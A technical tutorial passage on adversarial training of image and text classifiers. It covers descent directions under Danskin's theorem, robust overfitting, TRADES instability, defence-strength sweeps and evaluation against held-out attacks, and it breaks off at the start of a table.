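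The old attacked inputs can't replace the new attack. They were the worst inputs for the old weights, but training has just lowered the loss on inputs like them, and the attacker can choose others. The loss on the old inputs can't exceed the new robust loss, because they are still within the budget, but it may be far lower.

The old inputs are still useful for checking the new attack. If the new attack finds a lower loss than the old inputs give, its search has failed, perhaps because the update masked the gradients. A fair comparison evaluates both sets of inputs under both sets of weights and keeps each image's higher loss under each set of weights. Suppose that an image's old attacked version has a loss of 1.00 before the update and 0.80 after it, while the new version has 0.70 before and 0.95 after. The loss on the old version fell by 0.20, but the robust loss fell only from 1.00 to 0.95.

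| Predicted robust loss | Measured robust loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The update works, though it may be weak |
| Falls | Rises | The step is too long, or several attacks are about equally bad |
| Rises | Rises | The defence is misdirected, or the task outweighs it |
| Rises | Falls | The new attack failed, or the prediction used too few batches |

When the measurement doesn't match the prediction, the developer can repeat the test with a step a tenth as long. If the robust loss now falls, the original step was too long. If it rises at every step length, the update is reducing the loss under one attack and increasing it under another equally strong attack.

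### The dispute over Danskin's theorem

The usual argument that this can't happen rests on Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about the slope of a maximum. For one image, let φ(θ) be the robust loss. If the weights move in the direction d, the theorem gives

slope of φ along d = max over all worst-case δ of [ d·∇_θL(θ, x + δ, y) ]

When only one change δ reaches the maximum loss, the weight gradient at that attacked input is the gradient of the robust loss, so a short step against it lowers that loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed more broadly, in a corollary in their appendix, that a step against the gradient at any worst-case input lowers the robust loss, as long as the gradient isn't zero.

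*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary, in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal attack raises the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

For example, suppose that attacks A and B both give a loss of 1, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), and that both losses are linear in the weights. A step of 0.1 against A's gradient changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2), so A's loss changes by −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5 and B's by −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3.

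| Weight updates | Loss under A | Loss under B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One step against A's gradient | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| One step against A's, then one against B's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One step against (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two steps against (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The loss would fall to 0.5 if measured on the old attacked input, but it would be 1.3 under a new attack. A shorter step doesn't help, because the loss under B rises to 1 + 3s for any step size s.

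In their proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that the robust loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and wrongly concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. This is true of a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink. Here, Danskin's theorem gives a slope of max(5, −3) = 5 along (1, 2) and max(−5, 3) = 3 along (−1, −2), so the robust loss rises in both directions.

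*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture by one of Latorre's co-authors, uses a simpler function, the absolute value of x, which equals the maximum of xδ over δ from −1 to 1. At x = 0, every δ attains this maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the corollary implies that lowering x will lower the absolute value, which is false. No direction could have helped in this example, because x = 0 is already the minimum. The case with attacks A and B does not have this limitation, because a step against (1, 0) improves both losses.

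The problem comes from taking a maximum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) applies Danskin's theorem to a problem in which the inner search looks for the lowest loss. In that case, the gradient at any single solution gives a descent direction. In the example, the lower of the two losses falls from 1 to 0.5, and the rise in the other doesn't affect the minimum.

Mądry and colleagues were aware of other gaps. Their networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero, but they argued that training should never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima, so they suggested considering only a smaller region of the box in which the attack found is the worst one. They concluded that the update lowers the loss on that particular attacked input. This weaker claim still holds in the counterexample for a short enough step, but it doesn't guarantee a lower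 loss on other attacks. Later papers such as *TEAM* (2020) still cited the theorem as showing that these gradients give descent directions.

A poor attack can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the theorem needs at least one truly optimal attack, and that the gradient at a worse one can be zero. This would look like a weak defence signal, but the fix is a better attack, since putting more weight on the defence would only multiply a gradient of zero.

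Ties also affect the inner-product test. For the step against A's gradient, the predicted change is −0.5 if h is computed from A and +0.3 if it is computed from B. By Danskin's theorem, the larger value, +0.3, is correct. A developer who suspects ties should compute h from several starting points or rely on the re-attack test.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a replacement for the usual update, called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It attacks each image several times and computes a weight gradient for each attack. It then looks for the shortest vector that a weighted average of these gradients can produce, rescales that vector to length 1, and moves the weights against it. With a share α for attack A, the average is

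α(1, 2) + (1 − α)(1, −2) = (1, 4α − 2)

which is shortest at α = ½, where it equals (1, 0). The shortest average has a useful property. If its length is v, its inner product with every gradient in the set is at least v², so a short enough step against it lowers the loss under every attack found. If the shortest average is zero, no direction lowers all the losses at once to first order.

The guarantee covers only the attacks in the set, and getting it takes more computation. With three attacks of three PGD steps each, an update needs 12 forward-and-backward passes, compared with 4 for a single attack.

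Latorre and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD training and improved robustness faster in the early stages, using networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. They acknowledge that PGD training still performs better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a very common combination, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher adds in a lecture that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

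The text classifiers of Raina and colleagues give a little more evidence. With five PGD steps per attack, they compared DDi with three and with five attacks per text. After recalibration, accuracy under PWWS was 31.1% with three attacks and 28.1% with five, and accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.9% and 28.0%. The runs varied by several points, so the drop may be chance, but the results give no sign that covering more attacks helped. (DDi's rescaling of the gradient also produced the overconfidence described in the previous section, so its raw scores need checking.)

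### How often ties should matter

The table of steps suggests why a tie may do little harm. After the step against A's gradient, B is the worst attack, so the next attack step should find B. The second update then brings both losses to 0.8, the same value as two steps against (1, 0). The robust loss rises on the first update but falls over the two updates together. A single rise in the re-attack test is therefore weak evidence of misdirection, while a rise over 50 or 100 updates is much stronger evidence.

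Averaging over a batch may have a similar effect. If 128 images all have the gradients of A and B, and the attack lands on either at random, the average gradient is (1, c), where c is typically within about 0.18 of zero. A step against this gradient lowers both average losses whenever c is between −0.5 and 0.5, which would happen in more than 99% of batches. Real images don't all share the same gradients, so this is only a reason to expect ties to matter less in large batches.

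Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, but near ties seem common. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual images, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. But the attacked inputs were far apart, and the changes that produced them were nearly at right angles to one another. Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, shows the same pattern of distinct attacks with similar losses.

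With a near tie, the update raises the robust loss only if the step is long enough. If B starts at a loss of 0.98 instead of 1, a step of size s against A's gradient raises it to 0.98 + 3s. The robust loss exceeds its starting value of 1 only when s is above about 0.0067, so a lower learning rate fixes the problem, though it wouldn't with an exact tie.

It is still unclear how often the weight gradients of near-tied attacks oppose each other. Two very different changes to an image may require similar changes to the weights, in which case an update against one attack helps against both. A developer can measure this by attacking the same image from two random starting points and taking the inner product of the two weight gradients. In the example it is 1 − 4 = −3. If the inner product is positive for nearly all images, ties can't explain the failure, and DDi is unlikely to help. The developer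 has to measure each image separately, because averages over a batch can hide the conflict.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that large attack budgets scatter the gradients and slow training, and that a periodic learning-rate schedule improved robustness. In the inner-product test, scattered gradients should produce readings that vary widely around an average of the right sign, which is the pattern of an under-powered signal.

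### Why conflict with the task is not misdirection

A developer may also compare the defence gradient with the task gradient and find that they point in opposing directions. This shows that the defence interferes with the task, but not whether it lowers the robust loss. Suppose that the task gradient is (1, 0) and the robust-loss gradient h is (−0.5, 1), and consider two possible defences.

| Defence gradient | Inner product with task gradient | Inner product with h | Effect of a step against it |
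|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | −1 | +2.5 | Harms the task, lowers the robust loss |
| (2, −1) | +2 | −2 | Helps the task, raises the robust loss |

The sound defence, (−1, 2), conflicts with the task. Du and colleagues' rule switches off helper losses that conflict with the main loss, so with the task as the main loss it would drop the sound defence and keep (2, −1). For this purpose, the main loss has to be the robust loss under a held-out attacker.

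The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show the same thing in trained networks. The table gives percentage accuracies for the smaller of their two networks.

| Training | Clean images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7 | 0.8 |
| FGSM | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 79.4 | 43.7 |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points and FGSM training by only 5.3, so anyone judging by clean accuracy alone would choose FGSM training. These figures don't measure the conflict directly, because clean accuracy is an outcome and not a gradient, but they show that the drop in clean accuracy is a poor predictor of the defence's benefit.

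The size of the network affects the conflict too. With a network ten times as wide, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by only 7.9 points and reached slightly higher robust accuracy. Some very small networks gave the same answer for every image after PGD training, although ordinary training had made them accurate. A heavier defence weight would have made this worse, even though the attack and the loss were sound. Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of capacity, which calls for a larger network.

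Some conflict between the task gradient and an invariance penalty is necessary. The penalty in TRADES, for example, compares a model's clean and attacked outputs, so it is zero for a network that gives the same output for every image. If that output gives ten classes equal probability, the loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 on every image. Moving all the way to that state would lower the robust loss of a network that starts at 3, but raise that of a network that has already reached 1.5. The same penalty can therefore become misdirected as training proceeds, and the task gradient has to oppose it to keep the outputs for different classes apart.

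If the defence is sound but conflicts with the task, the developer can raise its weight above the break-even point, use a larger network, or remove the part of the defence gradient that opposes the task. For (−1, 2), removing that part leaves (0, 2), whose inner product with h is 2. The defence keeps 80% of its effect on the robust loss and, for a short step, no longer harms the task. The same operation leaves (2, −1) unchanged because that gradient doesn't oppose the task, so the robust loss still rises.

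## Varying the strength of the defence

The inner-product and re-attack tests cover one update, or at most about a hundred. A strength sweep compares complete training runs that differ in one setting: the defence weight, the number of attack steps, the perturbation budget, the length of training or the number of training examples. The developer keeps the test attack and its budget fixed, and for each run records accuracy on training images under the training attack and on test images under a held-out attack.

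Training with several values of w can distinguish a weak defence signal from a misdirected one, which a single run can't do. For one update, the change in robust loss, −s(h·g_task + w h·g_def), is linear in w with slope −s(h·g_def), so the task term doesn't affect the slope. If the defence signal is correctly directed, a larger w gives a lower robust loss, even below the break-even weight. Over a whole training run this is only approximate, because runs with different values of w reach different parameters.

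| Training attack, training images | Held-out attack, test images | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | The signal was under-powered |
| Improves | Stalls or falls | The signal is misdirected |
| Stays flat | Improves | Gradient masking inflated the first score at low strength |
| Falls | Falls | The step is too large, or the network too small |

A held-out curve that rises and then levels off may only mean that the defence has reached its limit.

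### How many attempts a comparison needs

Each point on the curve is an estimate. If an attack succeeds at rates p₁ and p₂ against two models, with n independent attempts on each, the 95% interval on the difference is about

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 500 attempts per model and success rates near 30%, the 95% interval for the difference between two models' success rates is about ±5.7 points. If the measured rate falls from 30% to 27%, the interval runs from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 2.6, so the true rate could have fallen or risen. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes about 1,800 attempts per model. Even then, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time if the true fall were 3 points. Detecting that fall 80% of the time takes about 3,700 attempts per model.

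Attacking both models on the same images reduces the number of images needed. Suppose the attack fools the first model on 150 of 500 images and the second on 135, with 125 images in common. The difference comes from the 35 images on which the attack fooled only one model, 25 for the first and 10 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(35 − 15²/500)/500, or 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a fall of 5.3. This interval excludes zero, so the 500 images are enough to establish the sign of the change. Pairing helps less if the two models fail on mostly different images.

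Repeated attacks on the same input are not independent. If 50 prompts get ten attempts each, and the correlation between attempts on the same prompt is 0.5, the 500 attempts carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±13 points.

The developer has to train several models with different random seeds at each setting and compare the averages, because using more test inputs doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

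### The defence weight in TRADES

Results from TRADES can vary widely between seeds. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used it to train two networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different seeds. One scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Most of the damage to the second network came from Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, which points to gradient masking.

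They then varied the defence weight and the batch size, training ten networks at each setting. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points.

| Defence weight | Unstable runs, batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

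Ten runs can't rule out a rare failure. A setting that fails 25% of the time would still produce no failures in about one in eighteen sets of ten runs. The learning rate also mattered, since cutting it from 0.05 to 0.01 at a weight of 3 and a batch size of 128 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to none.

In a further sweep, Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training and ran three seeds per weight. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

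| Defence weight | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 22.9 |
| 6 | 55.7 | 29.4 | 24.4 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increases accuracy under AutoAttack by 18 points, but a developer who tested only with PGD would conclude that the extra weight lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. The further gain of 1.5 points at weight 6 is too small to be sure of with three seeds (if the reported spreads are standard deviations, the interval runs from about −0.7 to +3.8).

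Higher penalty weights were safer, which is surprising because Li and colleagues trace the masking to the penalty itself. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, and the network can reduce it by making the attack fail. In unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, as in catastrophic overfitting, and the penalty's gradient spiked while the task's gradient stayed steady. The rule that strengthening a misdirected signal does more harm therefore has exceptions, which can be found by sweeping the weight.

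Their repair also suggests that the fault lies in where training ends up. At each epoch, they use the gradient at the attacked input to estimate how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best point in the box. A large value means the attack hasn't converged. When the value passes a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which produces large updates and pushes the network out of the bad region. With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the level of the stable runs.

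Teymourian and colleagues used TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a weight of 6, which the method's inventors recommend and which falls in the stable range. CIFAR-10 also seems less prone to the fault, since Li and colleagues found one unstable run in six at weight 1 and none at weights 3 or 6. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists the TRADES result among the open problems of gradient masking, for which it finds no procedure that covers every kind of model.

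### Training time and robust overfitting

Training for longer also strengthens a defence, but it usually lowers error on attacked test data at first and then raises it. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Error on attacked test images fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while error on attacked training images kept falling. They found the same pattern with other data and other defences.

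| Dataset | Training method | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | PGD | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 53.7 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The network really is becoming more robust on the training images, so a stronger attack on them wouldn't reveal this fault. Rice and colleagues contrast it with catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack does reveal on training images. A sweep therefore needs held-out images as well as a held-out attacker. Clean test error on CIFAR-10 fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the fault either.

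The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on validation images. With 1,000 images set aside for validation, a smaller network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint overall. Weight decay and two forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images to early stopping helped, lowering the error to 40.2%.

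Robust overfitting can also distort a comparison between defences. TRADES and PGD training were about equally good when both were stopped early. The reported robust error of 43.4% that had made TRADES seem a clear advance came from an early checkpoint. With the same network design and attack, PGD training stopped early reached 42.3%, and a difference of 1.1 points is within sampling error on 10,000 test images. A sweep should likewise compare settings using each one's best validation checkpoint.

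Later papers confirm the problem but don't settle its cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds it more severe at a budget of 8/255 than at 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes it as a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

### When more defence lowers robustness to its own attack

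In robust overfitting, the defence helps at first and does harm later. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) reports cases where adversarial training as a whole does harm, even though the test uses the same kind of attack as the training. This happens when training data are scarce and the attack is "directed", meaning that it concentrates on removing the information that identifies the class. A black square over part of an object does this, but a small change to every pixel usually doesn't, because it exploits the model's own weaknesses, which may have little to do with the object.

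Their linear model shows how the harm arises. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and d inputs. The first input is y·r/2, so it gives away the label, and the others are random noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can move the first input by up to ε, which is less than r/2, so a classifier that used only the first input would never make a mistake. There are fewer examples than noise inputs, however, so the noise alone can also separate the training data. Let γ be the margin by which it does so, which is roughly σ√((d − 1)/n) for n examples. Training to convergence then gives a classifier whose weights are proportional to

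( r − 2ε_train, 2γu )

where u is a direction of length 1 among the noise inputs. Training on attacked examples is the same as moving every example towards the boundary by ε_train. This makes the first input look less useful, so the classifier relies more on noise. Its robust error on new data is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / (σγ) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With r = 12, σ = 1, d = 1,000, n = 50 and a test budget of 4, γ is about 4.5. The robust error is then 0.4% with ordinary training, 3.7% with a training budget of 2, and 19% with a training budget of 4, which matches the test. The weight on the useful input has fallen from 12 to 4, while the weight on the noise has stayed near 9.

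Clarysse and colleagues prove that in this model the robust error always rises with the training budget. With 500 examples the formula gives only 0.2% at a budget of 4, so more data make the harm negligible. But the model never predicts a benefit, so it can't explain why adversarial training helps on larger samples of real images.

Those experiments used random subsets of CIFAR-10 and let the attacker black out any 2 by 2 square. During training, the attack used the input gradient to pick four promising positions and kept the most damaging one. At test time, it tried every position. Adversarial training raised the robust error on small subsets and lowered it on large ones. The table gives error rates in per cent for four network designs trained on 500 images. Susceptibility is the share of test images on which the attack changes the network's answer, whether the original answer was right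 or wrong.

| Network | Clean error, ordinary → adversarial | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44 → 52 | 50 → 40 | 64 → 66 |
| ResNet50 | 45 → 53 | 47 → 45 | 62 → 68 |
| VGG11 | 40 → 48 | 43 → 34 | 55 → 63 |
| VGG16 | 41 → 50 | 48 → 42 | 60 → 65 |

The defence did what its objective asked, and all four networks changed their answers less often under attack. They also made so many more mistakes on clean images that robust error rose anyway. (In the linear example, most of the extra errors come from greater susceptibility instead, so the two cases are less alike than the shared theory suggests.)

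Varying the strength of the training attack gave the clearest sign of misdirection. As the attack tried more positions, susceptibility fell and robust error rose. A developer who mistook the poor result for a weak signal and strengthened the attack would have made the model worse.

Results on the other datasets are consistent with this. For one dataset, Clarysse and colleagues pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto random backgrounds and let the attacker brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training hurt with fewer than about 200 images and helped with more. With 20 images and early stopping, it gave 33.5% robust error, compared with 29.1% for ordinary training, so robust overfitting explains only part of the harm. When the attacker applied motion blur to the bird instead, adversarial training hurt with 20 images but helped with 50. In a third dataset, a linear classifier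 was trained on 300 images to distinguish two hand gestures. Its robust error rose with the size of the mask used in training, and its weights showed that it relied more on the background.

Repeated CIFAR-10 runs changed the seed but not the sample of images, so the 2-point rise for ResNet34 might not appear with a different sample. But all four networks moved in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. Clarysse and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each kind of training, and ordinary training ended up with at least 100 times as much as adversarial training. This compares the best version of each fairly, but weight decay differed as well as the kind of training.

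### Steps, capacity and large budgets

Raising the defence weight also lengthens the update. If the task and defence gradients each have length 1 and are at right angles, their weighted sum has length 1.4 at a defence weight of 1 and 6.1 at a weight of 6. With plain gradient descent, the run at weight 6 takes steps more than four times as long, which alone may reduce robustness. Repeating that run with a quarter of the learning rate tests this. If robustness recovers, the longer steps caused the fall, not the defence.

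A fall at the top of the range may also reflect a lack of capacity, as in Mądry and colleagues' very small networks. Training a wider network tests for this. Extra width lowered robust error in Rice and colleagues' experiments but didn't prevent robust overfitting.

Training at large perturbation budgets is slower both early and late in a run. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* tracked networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0 to 8/255. In the first 2,000 batches, larger budgets gave smaller weight gradients, and the networks were slow to leave their starting region. In the last 2,000 batches, they gave larger gradients, so those networks had not settled. A run at a large budget may therefore score badly because its training is unfinished. Starting with a small budget and raising it gradually avoids much of the early difficulty.

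If the attacker's budget is large enough, the best linear classifier ignores its input. The paper proves this, and a case with a single input shows why. Suppose y·x has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and training sets a weight w between −1 and 1 to maximise the average of w·y·x. If m is the average of y·x in the training data, an attacker with budget ε reduces the classifier's average score from w·m to w·m − ε|w|. The best choice is w = 0 whenever m lies between −ε and ε. At ε = 1.5, a large training set gives an m close to 1, so training sets w to 0.

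With a small training set, m can exceed 1.5 by chance, and the classifier then learns something useful. The classifier's expected score on clean data is 0.30 with one training example, 0.32 with two, 0.30 with four, 0.16 with 16 and 0.02 with 64. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, by Min, Chen and Karbasi, proves more generally that when the budget is at least as large as the signal, more training data eventually worsens clean performance. The paper adds that budgets this large are unusual in practice.

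In this example, comparing one and two training examples would suggest that more data helps, while comparing four and 16 would suggest the opposite, so a sweep needs more than two settings. Four or five settings, each about double the last, give a better chance of seeing a reversal. The decision to strengthen the defence should be based on the slope near the setting in use.

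## Testing with attackers left out of training

Unlike a strength sweep, which varies the defence against a fixed test attack, the last check tests a fixed defence against different attackers. It shows how far the model's robustness extends beyond the attack used in training, and whether the defence weakened it against any other attack.

### Choosing the attackers

Attacks can differ in their settings, in how they search, and in the changes they can make. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of ten changes only a setting. A hard-label attack searches differently because it uses only the model's final answers, and an attack that warps an image makes a different kind of change. The sweep should leave out whole families of attack as well as settings.

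Maini and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. When they tested it against PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, its accuracy was 68.8%. The boundary attack, a hard-label attack, reduced accuracy to 18.2% under the same limit. Changing the limit but still testing only with PGD would not have revealed the gradient masking.

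*Robustness Tokens* (2025) makes a similar mistake in a milder form. Its defence adds a few tokens to an image model and trains them against PGD. The tokens raised the smallest model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 29.5%, which the paper presents as generalisation to different kinds of attack. But two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD, so the test covers new settings and some new search methods, not a wholly new family of attacks.

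The developer should write down the attacks, their budgets and the main comparisons before training starts. If the developer uses an attack to help choose a checkpoint or a defence weight, that attack no longer gives a fair test, even if it never produced a training input.

The list includes an adaptive attacker, someone who studies the finished defence and designs an attack against it. Nobody can specify this attack in advance, but the developer can fix its time and computing power. For a fair comparison, the undefended model has to be attacked with the same effort. Suppose an adaptive attack cuts the defended model's accuracy to 12%, while a standard attack leaves the undefended model at 18%. The defence may still have helped, because the same effort might have cut the undefended model's accuracy to 5%.

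### Matching the budgets

A budget of 8/255 per pixel has no obvious equivalent for an attack that adds snow to a picture. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, set budgets by their effect on models trained against each attack. The smallest budget costs such a model almost no accuracy. The largest either pushes its accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. They choose six budgets in this range and compute

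score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

If a model's accuracies at the six budgets add up to 250 points, and the best specially trained models reach a total of 400, the score is 62.5. Testing at several budgets mattered for one network trained against changes of limited Euclidean length, because it seemed to resist an attack that warps the image, but only at small budgets.

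The undefended model's accuracy must also be high enough for a drop to show. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Harm can be hard to detect at scores that low, so the sweep should include budgets at which the undefended model still gets 20% to 50% right.

Each model should also face the same amount of searching by the attacker. Maini and colleagues found that using up to ten random restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across their models. One of their networks scored 58.4% in their evaluation and 65.2% in a lighter one modelled on earlier work. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

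### Reading a table of training and test attacks

The results go into a table with a row for each training method, a row for the undefended model and a column for each test attack. The table below gives accuracies in per cent from Raina and colleagues for film-review classifiers trained without gradient normalisation. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters.

| Training | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
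|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (undefended) | 89.0 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| DeepWordBug examples | 87.1 | 34.7 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 37.4 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 33.7 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| FreeLB | 88.7 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 33.6 | 15.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |

For the DeepWordBug row, the training data included texts that DeepWordBug had found against an ordinary model. PGD and FreeLB instead attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. ASCC also attacks the embeddings, but restricts each change to a mixture of the word's synonyms. All four test attacks are therefore held out for PGD, FreeLB and ASCC.

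Training on DeepWordBug examples raised accuracy under that attack by 17.3 points, but by only 4.5 under TextFooler, 5.7 under PWWS and 3.4 under BAE. The defence is well directed but narrow, since the gains on the held-out attacks are between a fifth and a third of the gain on the training attack. Adding more DeepWordBug examples would probably help less than adding examples from a word-replacement attack, though that attack could then no longer be used as a held-out test.

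PGD training gave gains of 2 to 6 points under all four attacks, as one would expect from a weak signal. Strengthening the signal is a reasonable next step.

ASCC improved accuracy under three attacks but lowered it under TextFooler, from 17.8% to 15.1%. This is surprising, because TextFooler replaces words with similar ones and ASCC trains on mixtures of synonyms. Lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop, because TextFooler's success rate on reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack also rose, from 80.0% to 82.8%.

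But ASCC's accuracy under TextFooler had a spread of 2.2 points, nearly as large as the 2.7-point drop, so the result suggests harm but doesn't establish it. The table also contains 16 comparisons with the undefended model. If they were independent and no defence had any effect, there would be a 56% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. The natural follow-up is to train more ASCC models with new seeds and test them against TextFooler alone.

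| Training attack | Held-out attacks | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | Small gains | Under-powered signal | Strengthen the defence |
| Large gain | Little or no change | Narrow defence, or gradient masking | Check for masking, then train on more kinds of attack |
| Gain or loss | Accuracy below the undefended model | Misdirected signal for those attacks | Change the objective or the training attack |

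The only direct evidence that a defence is misdirected is that the defended model is less accurate than the undefended one under an attack left out of training. If the two are equally accurate, the defence has neither helped nor harmed the model against that attack.

Losses are also harder to fake than gains, because masking in the defended model can only raise its measured accuracy. (Masking in the undefended model could create a false loss. Recalibration barely changed the undefended classifier's scores here, so overconfidence is an unlikely explanation.)

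### Training against several kinds of change

Image researchers usually limit an attack in one of three ways. The ℓ∞ limit, or box, caps the change to each pixel. The ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, so an ℓ1 attack can change a few pixels a lot.

Maini and colleagues reproduce a table for handwritten digits from earlier work by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, and add their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), in the last row. The table also includes an undefended model. An image counts towards the final column only if every attack fails on it.

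| Training | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (undefended) | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| MSD (all three) | 75.9 | 67.9 | 74.8 | 65.2 |

Training on ℓ∞ attacks gained 91 points against those attacks and almost nothing against the others. Training on ℓ2 attacks helped greatly against ℓ1 attacks, and vice versa. Neither kind of training helped against ℓ∞ attacks, and the table can't show whether either did harm, because the undefended model already scored zero against them.

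MSD builds a single attack by trying an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move at each step and keeping the one that raises the loss most. Simpler methods run three separate attacks and train on either the most damaging result or all three. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against all attacks was 47.0% with MSD, 40.6% when training on all three results and 34.9% when training on the most damaging one. Training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gave 15.6%.

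The simpler methods were also unreliable on handwritten digits. In a search over training settings, nearly all the networks scored above 50% when tested only with gradient attacks. When one gradient-free attack was added to the tests, networks trained on the most damaging result scored above 40% in only a tenth of the settings.

A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ1 attacks did worst of all. It scored 69.1% against the PGD attack it had trained on, but 7.9% when other attacks within the same limit were added to the test. On photographs with ordinary damage such as blur and noise, which are not attacks, it scored 57.8%. An undefended network scored 66.0% on these photographs, and the five other defences scored between 70.8% and 82.7%. The ℓ1 network also got only 73.3% of clean photographs right, so general inaccuracy may explain much of its lower score on damaged ones.

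Once training includes every family of attack, no unseen family is left for testing. A developer can instead leave out one family at a time. When Maini and colleagues removed ℓ2 attacks from MSD training on digits, accuracy against ℓ2 PGD fell by only 2 points. This suggests that training on the other two families provided most of the protection that ℓ2 attacks would have added. But they tested this only with PGD, which had greatly overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of another of their digit classifiers.

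### Attacks that the defence never trained on

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from six attacks that developers are not supposed to train on. Four were new: fog, snow, a striped noise pattern and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. The other two are ℓ1 changes and warping. The researchers tested networks trained with ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size on 100 classes of ImageNet. All figures except clean accuracy are scores calculated with the formula above.

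| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
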